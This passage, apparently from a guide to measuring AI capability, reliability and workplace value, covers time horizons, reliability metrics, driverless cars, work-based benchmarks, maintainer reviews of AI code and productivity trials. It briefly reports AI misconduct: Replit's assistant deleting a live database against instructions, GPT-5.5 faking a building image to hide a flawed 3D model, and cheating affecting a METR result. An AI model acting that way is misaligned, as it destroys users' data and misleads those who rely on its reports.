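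A rater should therefore use a measured 80% horizon rather than calculate one from the 50% figure. Extrapolating to 99% is worse. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while extending METR's curve through the two published points gives about 7 seconds. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain" and suspects that the odd gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons may be noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper, reports that the data were too limited to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

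### The state of horizon measurement

In 2026, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its newly expanded suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, METR had little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. METR began to label every measurement over 16 hours unreliable, and in June its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

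METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to press reports relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anyone repeating the working-week figure should state its success rate, since the task length at 80% success could be a day or less.

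The models did worse on work that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore applies to work whose results a program can check.

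### Reliability beyond repeated success

A system that succeeds in every test run can still fail in use, because users phrase requests differently or because its one failure in a hundred deletes their files. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures across the four.

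They applied these to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, doing each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail.

They measure consistency of outcome by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because constant failure also scores 1, the score should be read alongside the success rate. In the table of systems that all average 70%, the scores from top to bottom would be 0.16, 0.52 and 1. Using only five runs per task raises the score slightly, since coin-flipping would average 0.2 instead of 0. Even so, consistency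 was low for all the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions, capped at 1. If rewording the instruction reduces the number of accounts the system reconciles correctly from 31 to 25, its robustness to rewording is 0.81. Most of the models handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. That weakness is more worrying for an office, because staff often phrase the same request in different ways.

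A system is predictable if users can tell when to trust it. The researchers asked each agent how confident it was after each task, then measured its calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success, so an agent that claims 80% should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures how often a success got a higher confidence score than a failure. An agent that claims 70% on every task and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the bookkeeper decide which accounts to check. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

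Safety here means only that harm is limited when something goes wrong. The measure combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, with how serious the breach is. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most breaches were minor. The most common were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide one disaster among 99 good runs. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

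Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The evidence is narrow because it covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each. An AI model judged the rule-breaking, and the overall score is an equally weighted average that other researchers might construct differently. The newest models in the study were from the same generation as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its results don't show how reliable GPT-6 Astra is.

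### Driverless cars

Driving shows how far an impressive demonstration can be from dependable service. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They operated the accelerator and brakes and steered the other 50 miles or so themselves.

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about 7 miles. Five vehicles finished the following year's race. Google began a driverless car project in 2009, which later became the company Waymo. In October 2020 Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Even 31 years after the crossing, the cars operate only in areas the company has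 prepared for, which makes the service level 4 on the SAE scale.

Suppose the 1995 system needed help once every 50 miles. American drivers have a crash that reaches the police roughly once every 500,000 miles, so matching them would mean cutting the failure rate tenfold four times. Each cut tends to require different work because the causes of failure change. Better lane-finding may remove most failures on faded road markings, but it doesn't help when a construction worker waves traffic through a red light, and such cases may be the main problem once the faded markings are dealt with. Finding the remaining faults also takes ten times as much driving after each cut. Engineers who want to study ten failures need 500 miles of driving at the first rate and 5 million at the last.

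Some failures appear only when a service is large. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and so many Waymo cars stalled in the streets that the company suspended its service there. California suspended the driverless permits of a competitor, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, after one accident in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. General Motors later stopped funding the service.

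The 25 years that self-driving cars took to reach paid service don't predict how long other kinds of AI will take. The cars also had to wait for cheaper sensors, detailed maps and regulators' approval. A new general-purpose model may remove several kinds of failure at once, and far more failures are acceptable in many office tasks than in driving.

### Setting the bar and proving it

How reliable a system must be depends partly on whether anyone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. If someone checks the work, whether using the system breaks even depends on how long checking takes. If no one does, the reliability required depends on how serious an error would be.

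Let *V* be what the firm saves on each task by not paying a person, *L* the cost of an error, *h* the person's error rate and *f* the system's. Handing the work over pays if the saving exceeds the cost of the extra errors, *V* > (*f* − *h*)*L*, which means

*f* < *h* + *V*/*L*

Suppose letting the system reconcile an account unchecked saves $40, and a bookkeeper gets one account in 200 wrong. If an error costs $400 to fix, the system breaks even when it gets 10.5% of accounts wrong. If an error costs $4,000, it breaks even at 1.5%, and at $40,000, 0.6%. A tenfold rise in the cost of an error can therefore make the same system lose money instead of saving it.

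This rule works for losses that a firm can absorb and average out, but not for errors that could kill someone or bankrupt the firm. The usual practice for those errors is to limit how often they may happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Demonstrating a high success rate takes more trials than people tend to expect. If a system succeeds 99% of the time, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5% at 299 trials. A tester who sees 299 successes and no failures can therefore claim a success rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence.

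| Claimed success rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless service would need to drive some 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Companies therefore compare their driverless cars with human drivers mostly on more common kinds of crash.

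The trials have to be different tasks, drawn from the work the system will get. Running 50 accounts six times each gives 300 results, but because repeated runs of the same account often agree, those results may contain little more information than running each account once. Fifty accounts without a failure support a claimed success rate of only 94%.

A system will usually need to be more than 99% reliable to pass a test for 99% reliability. A system that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. As with readiness levels, the count starts again if the company replaces the model.

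## Testing the system on work as professionals do it

A firm can run hundreds of trials and still learn little about how well the system would handle the firm's own work if the test accounts are tidier than the ones its bookkeepers receive. It can avoid this by building the test from jobs its staff have already done.

### Building a test from real work

To test the reconciliation system this way, the firm should draw accounts at random from the log of those its bookkeepers closed last quarter. Staff choosing from memory tend to pick unusual accounts, and a software vendor will pick ones that suit its product. For each account, the system should start with what the bookkeeper had, including the same folder, with its duplicate statements and last year's files, and the same access to the email account where a missing credit note may be. The bookkeeper also knew things that nobody had written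 down, such as which supplier always invoices twice. The testers have to decide whether the system may ask about these, and they should record any answer they give as help.

Tidying the material beforehand can raise the score a great deal. Suppose 70% of the accounts come with a complete folder, and the system gets 75% of those right. For the other 30%, somebody has to find a missing document, and the system gets only 25% of those right. On a random sample it will score

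(0.7 × 75%) + (0.3 × 25%) = 60%.

If the testers complete every folder before they start, the score may rise to about 75%, because they have done the searching themselves.

The best judge is someone who would have to use the result, such as the financial controller who signs off the accounts. She should review the system's reconciliations mixed with some by paid bookkeepers who had the same folders, without knowing which are which. The bookkeepers' work provides a baseline, because she will reject some of it too. If she accepts 60% of the system's reconciliations and 80% of the bookkeepers', the system's work is accepted three-quarters as often as that of the people it might replace. The firm should also record what each reconciliation cost and how long it took.

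### Three tests with very different scores

Several organisations have built tests like this for whole sectors of the economy. OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025. Its tasks are based on the representative work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices. An expert sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional. The result counts as a win, tie or loss for the model, according to Epoch AI.

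The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that clients had bought from freelancers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. One project asks for a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features, all from photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

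SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 2 November 2026. Its tasks take place in simulated workplaces, and the agent has to find the relevant information itself. Under30CEO, a business site, describes a finance task about a fund buying roughly 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The facts are spread across about 2,000 files.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
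|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 largely digital occupations | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance |
| Who supplied the tasks | Professionals, who wrote them for the test | Freelancers, from past projects | 14 specialist start-ups |
| Information | Everything needed, and little else | Everything needed, and little else | A simulated workplace to search |
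| Time | About 7 hours for a person, on average | About 29 hours for a person, on average | 8-hour limit for the agent |
| Success | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | Evaluators find the work at least as good as the freelancer's | The attempt passes, averaged over three attempts |
| Highest score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) | 12% (November 2026) |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports the 84.9%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports the 16.1%, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved. The evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to Fable 5. If it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%, well above the 8.3% of the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8.

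### Why the scores differ

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Because the same model took both tests, the difference has to come from the work, the tools or the standard of success.

The type of work is probably the largest cause. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that usually produce Office documents. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate design, animation or engineering software, and the Center for AI Safety considers hands-on use of professional software to be what current agents do worst. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model was still flawed.

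The evidence for a second explanation, that longer tasks are harder, is weaker than it looks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. APEX-Agents tasks take experts only about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, yet in February 2026 the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. APEX-Agents may be harder because the agent has to find what it needs in a cluttered file system that includes duplicates and unrelated projects. Its makers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, which would lower the scores even if the files were well organized.

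SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for giving the model every detail it needs in each task, although gathering information is a large part of most jobs. A tool that does well with a complete brief may fail in an office when it has to search old emails and PDFs.

GDPval's standard of success also makes it easier to do well on. The 74% in February combined 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons, and so would win or tie 57%. A model therefore needs a score somewhat above 50% to match the professionals. A model can also win a comparison with work that isn't good enough to send to a client, if the professional's version was worse. And a loss counts the same whether it came from a clumsy layout or a ruinous error, though the error would matter far more to the client.

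GDPx's headline score includes no such human comparison. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12% overall. Because all 11 fields count equally and it scored zero in two, it averaged nearly 15% across the other nine. Buyers in chip design and law should therefore draw different conclusions from the overall score.

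Accounting for price also changes the comparison. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task, while Carbon cost $16.29 and scored 10.9%. Dividing cost by success rate gives roughly $430 per success for Opus 5.5 and $150 for Carbon. These figures exclude the cost of paying someone to check which attempts succeeded.

### Who made the tests, and who marks them

OpenAI sells AI systems, so it benefits when they do well on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work. The 14 start-ups that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit from tests that expose what models can't yet do. Scale AI has a similar interest in the Remote Labor Index. Scores are high on OpenAI's test and low on the data sellers' tests, which fits their interests but doesn't show that anyone distorted a result. GDPval's experts judge the work blind, and the Remote Labor Index uses work that clients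 paid for, which helps protect against tasks invented to make a point.

Mercor, which describes its business as connecting experts with AI laboratories, has the same kind of interest, but its results still deserve attention. It wrote 132 new tasks to extend the public part of GDPval, and its leaderboard lists each model's score on the public tasks and on the extended test.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's extended test | Difference |
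|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

Fable 5 has the lowest of these scores on the public tasks and the highest on the extended test. If Mercor's tasks were only harder, the scores would probably fall but their order would stay roughly the same. The change in order suggests that some models had improved specifically on the public tasks, perhaps because developers had been able to train on them or on close imitations since 2025. It could also mean that Mercor's tasks require a different mix of skills.

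These scores shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's 84.9%, even though some are close to it. Mercor uses an AI model to judge the work, leaves out seven tasks that involve video or archive files, and averages the score over four runs, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*.

Using an AI judge is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it can badly inflate the scores. When the Remote Labor Index tested one, the automation rate came out about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8 and almost three times too high for GPT-5.5, which would have raised GPT-5.5's rate from 6.3% to about 18%. The AI judge still ranked the models correctly, so one may be good enough for choosing between two products, but not for deciding whether either can do the job. To catch GPT-5.5's fake picture, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and an AI judge is bad at this for the same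 reason the agent was.

Human judges disagree too. According to Under30CEO's account of the GDPx report, experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of GDPval. A difference of two or three points between models may therefore depend on who graded the work.

Realistic tests also go out of date. More than half of GDPval's tasks rely on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still to come, and a model can now look up what happened. OpenAI now uses an internal second version with longer workflows from real projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on this version by 6.2 percentage points, but outsiders can't check the result because the test is internal.

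### Code that passes its tests but that nobody would accept

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because work that a benchmark has marked correct can be shown to the people who would have to maintain it. METR did this with SWE-bench Verified, which has separate problems with faulty tests and leaked answers. A developer who wants to change a shared software project submits a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 of its 500 problems. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

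The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. The models are therefore not to blame for every rejection, since some come from maintainers being strict or differing in taste.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points lower than the automatic ones before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment may be slightly unfair to the models, since a reviewer could have recognised a human fix that was already part of the project.

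The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes passed the tests but didn't resolve the problem. Others resolved it but broke something else, or worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons can show progress that isn't visible in the share of fixes that maintainers would merge. That share hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but on many problems the newer model's fix failed only on code quality, where the older model's had failed the automatic tests. This is progress because a maintainer can tidy up working code much more easily than she can repair code that doesn't work.

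METR asked the maintainers how far each fix had got towards something they would merge. The models' scores still fell by about half when any fix rated above 80% counted as a success, which suggests that the maintainers weren't just rejecting code over minor problems.

The study used only one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on, though METR told them that the code had passed the benchmark's tests and asked them to overlook it if the model hadn't written its own tests. METR also found signs that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the automatic ones, but this result disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time, so it is too weak to support a forecast.

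### Research that stops short of an answer

Code can be checked automatically, at least in part, but much less of research can. AI-written papers have usually been judged by academic reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations" as an alternative. An agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's work. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't have learned the answer from it in training, and the graders know the question well because they have worked on it themselves.

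The researchers, from Princeton University, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but could not make substantial progress on the research questions.

An evaluation that scored only whether the experiments ran would have given these agents full marks. The result is good evidence that doing the engineering and answering the research question are separate abilities, and a rater should grade them separately. But the experiment covered only two papers, and authors who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. It also dates from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and other stronger models, so it is poor evidence of how long agents will remain unable to answer the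 research question.

### Work that no benchmark covers

Even a large set of realistic tests covers only part of what people do for a living. One group of researchers matched individual benchmark items to the activities and skills in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Their main finding, given on the project page *AI Agents for Human Work*, is that agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other kinds of work. Those other kinds of work make up a slightly smaller share of pay than of employment. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that US employers pay people in computing and mathematics about $564 billion a year, compared with $870 billion for office and administrative support and $1,326 billion for management.

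GDPval covered more than any other benchmark, with 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. All the benchmarks together covered 85.4% of skills but only 56.5% of activities. Adding every other benchmark to GDPval therefore extends the coverage of activities by less than nine points. For more than two-fifths of them, a rater has no benchmark score at all and has to build her own test. (OpenAI's statement that GDPval covers the majority of work activities refers to the 44 occupations it chose, so it doesn't conflict with the 47.8%.)

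A list of activities also leaves out much of what a job involves. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* mentions attending meetings, hearing industry gossip over lunch and gaining clients' trust over time. OpenAI itself said when it launched GDPval that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would change how people work more than it would replace them. Staff would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is more critical. It calls the approach of predicting automation from increasingly complex benchmarks "fundamentally flawed" and uses GDPval as its main example.

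That criticism applies to forecasts about jobs. It applies much less to a narrower claim, such as that a system can write a quote from a price list to a professional standard, and most buyers need only the narrower claim.

### When a realistic test understates a system

A realistic test can still give too low a score, most often because it allows the system only one submission. In GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the system gets a single set of instructions and delivers the result without feedback along the way. A freelancer would have sent a sketch first and asked whether the client liked it. Human programmers revise their code after reviews, and OpenAI has pointed out that the pull requests behind coding benchmarks often followed long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could solve many of the problems with code quality,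 and it doesn't claim that models are unable to pass a maintainer's review.

Testers can measure the effect of feedback by adding a round of comments. Suppose a maintainer accepts 50 of a system's 100 fixes, comments on the other 50, and then accepts 30 of the revised versions. The system scores 50% on first submission and 80% after one round of feedback. Both figures are worth publishing, along with the time the maintainer spent writing comments, since a firm has to pay for that time.

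The tools can hold a system back as well. In the first tests with the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour for projects that took people an average of 29 hours. Their computers had little of the relevant software and ran Linux, so standard programs such as Photoshop didn't work. The team later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so poor tools were evidently not the main obstacle for that model. By July 2026 the agents were running in developers' everyday harnesses, which the team had extended to let them operate graphical programs. The rise in the best score from 2.5% to 16.1% since the launch therefore reflects better harnesses as well as better models, and nobody has published a clear breakdown of how much each contributed. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better on GDPval with more reasoning effort,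 context and scaffolding.

Safety filters are a third cause. SemiAnalysis reports that the filters lowered the GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, Astra moves from third place to first. Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to its looser filters. A laboratory buying a model for biology should still count refusals in the score, because its staff will run into them.

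Finally, a system can fail all of these tests and still be useful. An agent that loses to a professional in every comparison may write a first draft that saves her three hours, but that saving wouldn't raise its automation rate. Patwardhan and colleagues address this possibility by estimating whether a model overseen by a person could do GDPval's tasks faster and more cheaply than an expert alone. Their estimate can't replace a trial in which people use the system, because it has to assume how long they will spend checking the work and how many of the mistakes they will catch.

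## Measuring what people gain from using the system

An agent's first draft saves a professional time, but she also has to spend time finding its mistakes. To measure the net effect, researchers compare work done with and without the system, randomly choosing which people or tasks get it.

Random assignment matters because people who take up a new tool differ from those who don't. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at one software company were already submitting far more code than their colleagues before they had the tools. Anyone comparing users with non-users there would have attributed this existing difference to the tools. A randomised controlled trial makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the AI.

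A test of the system alone shows whether the output is right. A trial with users also measures the time they spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and fixing the output, as well as the facts they forget to mention, the wrong answers they believe and the right ones they ignore. It also measures how well people do without the system, which is the "before" term in Mondal and Bhardwaj's formula for utility. A system that gets 90% of accounts right adds little for a bookkeeper who gets 95% right in the same time.

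Researchers have to decide whether they are measuring the effect of offering a tool or of using it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial with 238 physicians at UCLA, some of whom got one of two AI "scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other, DAX, had no statistically significant effect. But physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla changed nothing in the other visits, it cut note time by roughly 30% in the visits where physicians used it. The 30% is the relevant figure for a physician deciding whether to switch Nabla on, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it needs the 9.5%, which includes the visits where physicians leave it off.

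The measured gain also depends on which outcome a trial uses. In another trial that Lobentanzer cites, students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, while those who had studied without it scored 68.5%. A trial that ended when the students finished studying would not have measured this difference.

### When handing over a task saves time

Suppose a person needs *H* minutes to do a task herself. Handing it to the system takes *R* minutes of her time, mostly for checking the result, and the system succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, she does the task from scratch. Her average time is then

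*R* + (1 − *p*)*H*

Handing over saves time only if this is less than *H*. Subtracting *H* from both sides leaves *R* − *pH* < 0, or

*p* > *R*/*H*

If an account takes 60 minutes by hand, checking takes 30 and the system succeeds 70% of the time, the average time with the system is 30 + (0.3 × 60) = 48 minutes. The system breaks even at a success rate of 50%. The bookkeeper in the first section spent 35 minutes on preparation and checking, so her break-even rate was 58%. She saved only a minute because the system's success rate was only slightly higher, at 60%.

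Faster checking can save as much time as a better model. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and a person spends 30 minutes checking the system's output, then redoes the task by hand if the output is wrong. With a 70% success rate, the task takes 48 minutes on average. Cutting the check to 15 minutes lowers the average to 33 minutes, and so does raising the success rate to 95%. The same system can also help a beginner and slow an expert down. With a 30-minute check, a beginner who needs two hours by hand saves time if the success rate is above 25%, while an expert who needs 35 minutes saves time only if it is above 86%.

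This simple version assumes that checking catches every error and that failed output is worthless. To relax both assumptions, let *c* be the share of errors she catches, *F* the time she needs to put right a failure she has caught, and *L* the time that a missed error costs somebody later. The average becomes

*R* + (1 − *p*)(*cF* + (1 − *c*)*L*)

| What happens when the system fails | Average time at *p* = 0.7 | Break-even *p* |
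|---|---|---|
| She catches it and starts again (60 minutes) | 48 minutes | 50% |
| She catches it and can use half of the output (30 minutes) | 39 minutes | 0% |
| She catches it, but untangling the output makes the job longer (75 minutes) | 52.5 minutes | 60% |
| She misses one failure in five, and each miss costs 5 hours later | 62.4 minutes | 72% |

In the last row the system loses time overall, but nobody timing the bookkeeper would notice. She skips the repairs for every error she misses, so by the time she signs off she has spent an average of only 44.4 minutes, less than a careful checker would. A trial that records speed without quality can therefore reward careless checking. (A fair comparison also charges the bookkeeper for the mistakes she makes by hand.)

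People often check less than the rule requires. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests by AI agents in a set of popular software projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have looked at some of them without leaving a comment.

### Developers who were slower but felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial of AI programming tools that METR ran in early 2025. The 16 developers recruited had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict quality standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether the developer could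 use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

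The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and idling. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. These figures can't be used directly in the break-even rule, because a developer may ask for many suggestions during one task. Timing the whole task avoids that problem. The rule does fit the finding that developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best, where *H* would be small. Becker and colleagues regard such breakdowns as only suggestive, since 16 developers are too few to test them properly.

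The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the 19% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of current tools. Even in 2025, it applied only to experts working on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

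The finding that people misjudge their own gains is less likely to be out of date, because other studies have found it too. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes, 86.5% of whom thought they were spending less time on documentation. Whether a physician thought so had no overall association with the measured change. People can also underestimate their gains. In an earlier trial, programmers who used GitHub Copilot on a small, self-contained task finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. METR (2026), discussing its own survey, calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It considers them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

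### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

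METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably deterred more. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

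A trial can understate how much time AI saves if participants withhold the tasks on which it helps most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save her 6 minutes on each of eight tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other two. It would save about 25% of her time across all ten, but if she withholds those two, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. The reanalysis deliberately uses assumptions that lean towards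 high speedups, and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess.

The refusals show that developers value the tools, but they are poor evidence that the tools make developers faster. Most developers in the first trial also thought well of tools that were slowing them down, and some said that working with AI took less effort. A person might reasonably pay for less effort even if it saved no time.

Other designs have drawbacks too. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to comply. It could also set everyone the same tasks so that developers can't withhold any, but set tasks tend to be less like real work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from picking tasks, but it would put off even more of the keenest AI users and make an effect harder to detect. Timing tasks is also difficult, because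 developers who run several agents at once can't easily say how long any one task took. METR's follow-up covers tools from August 2025 to early 2026, so it doesn't measure the speedup from later models.

### Patients who did worse than the model

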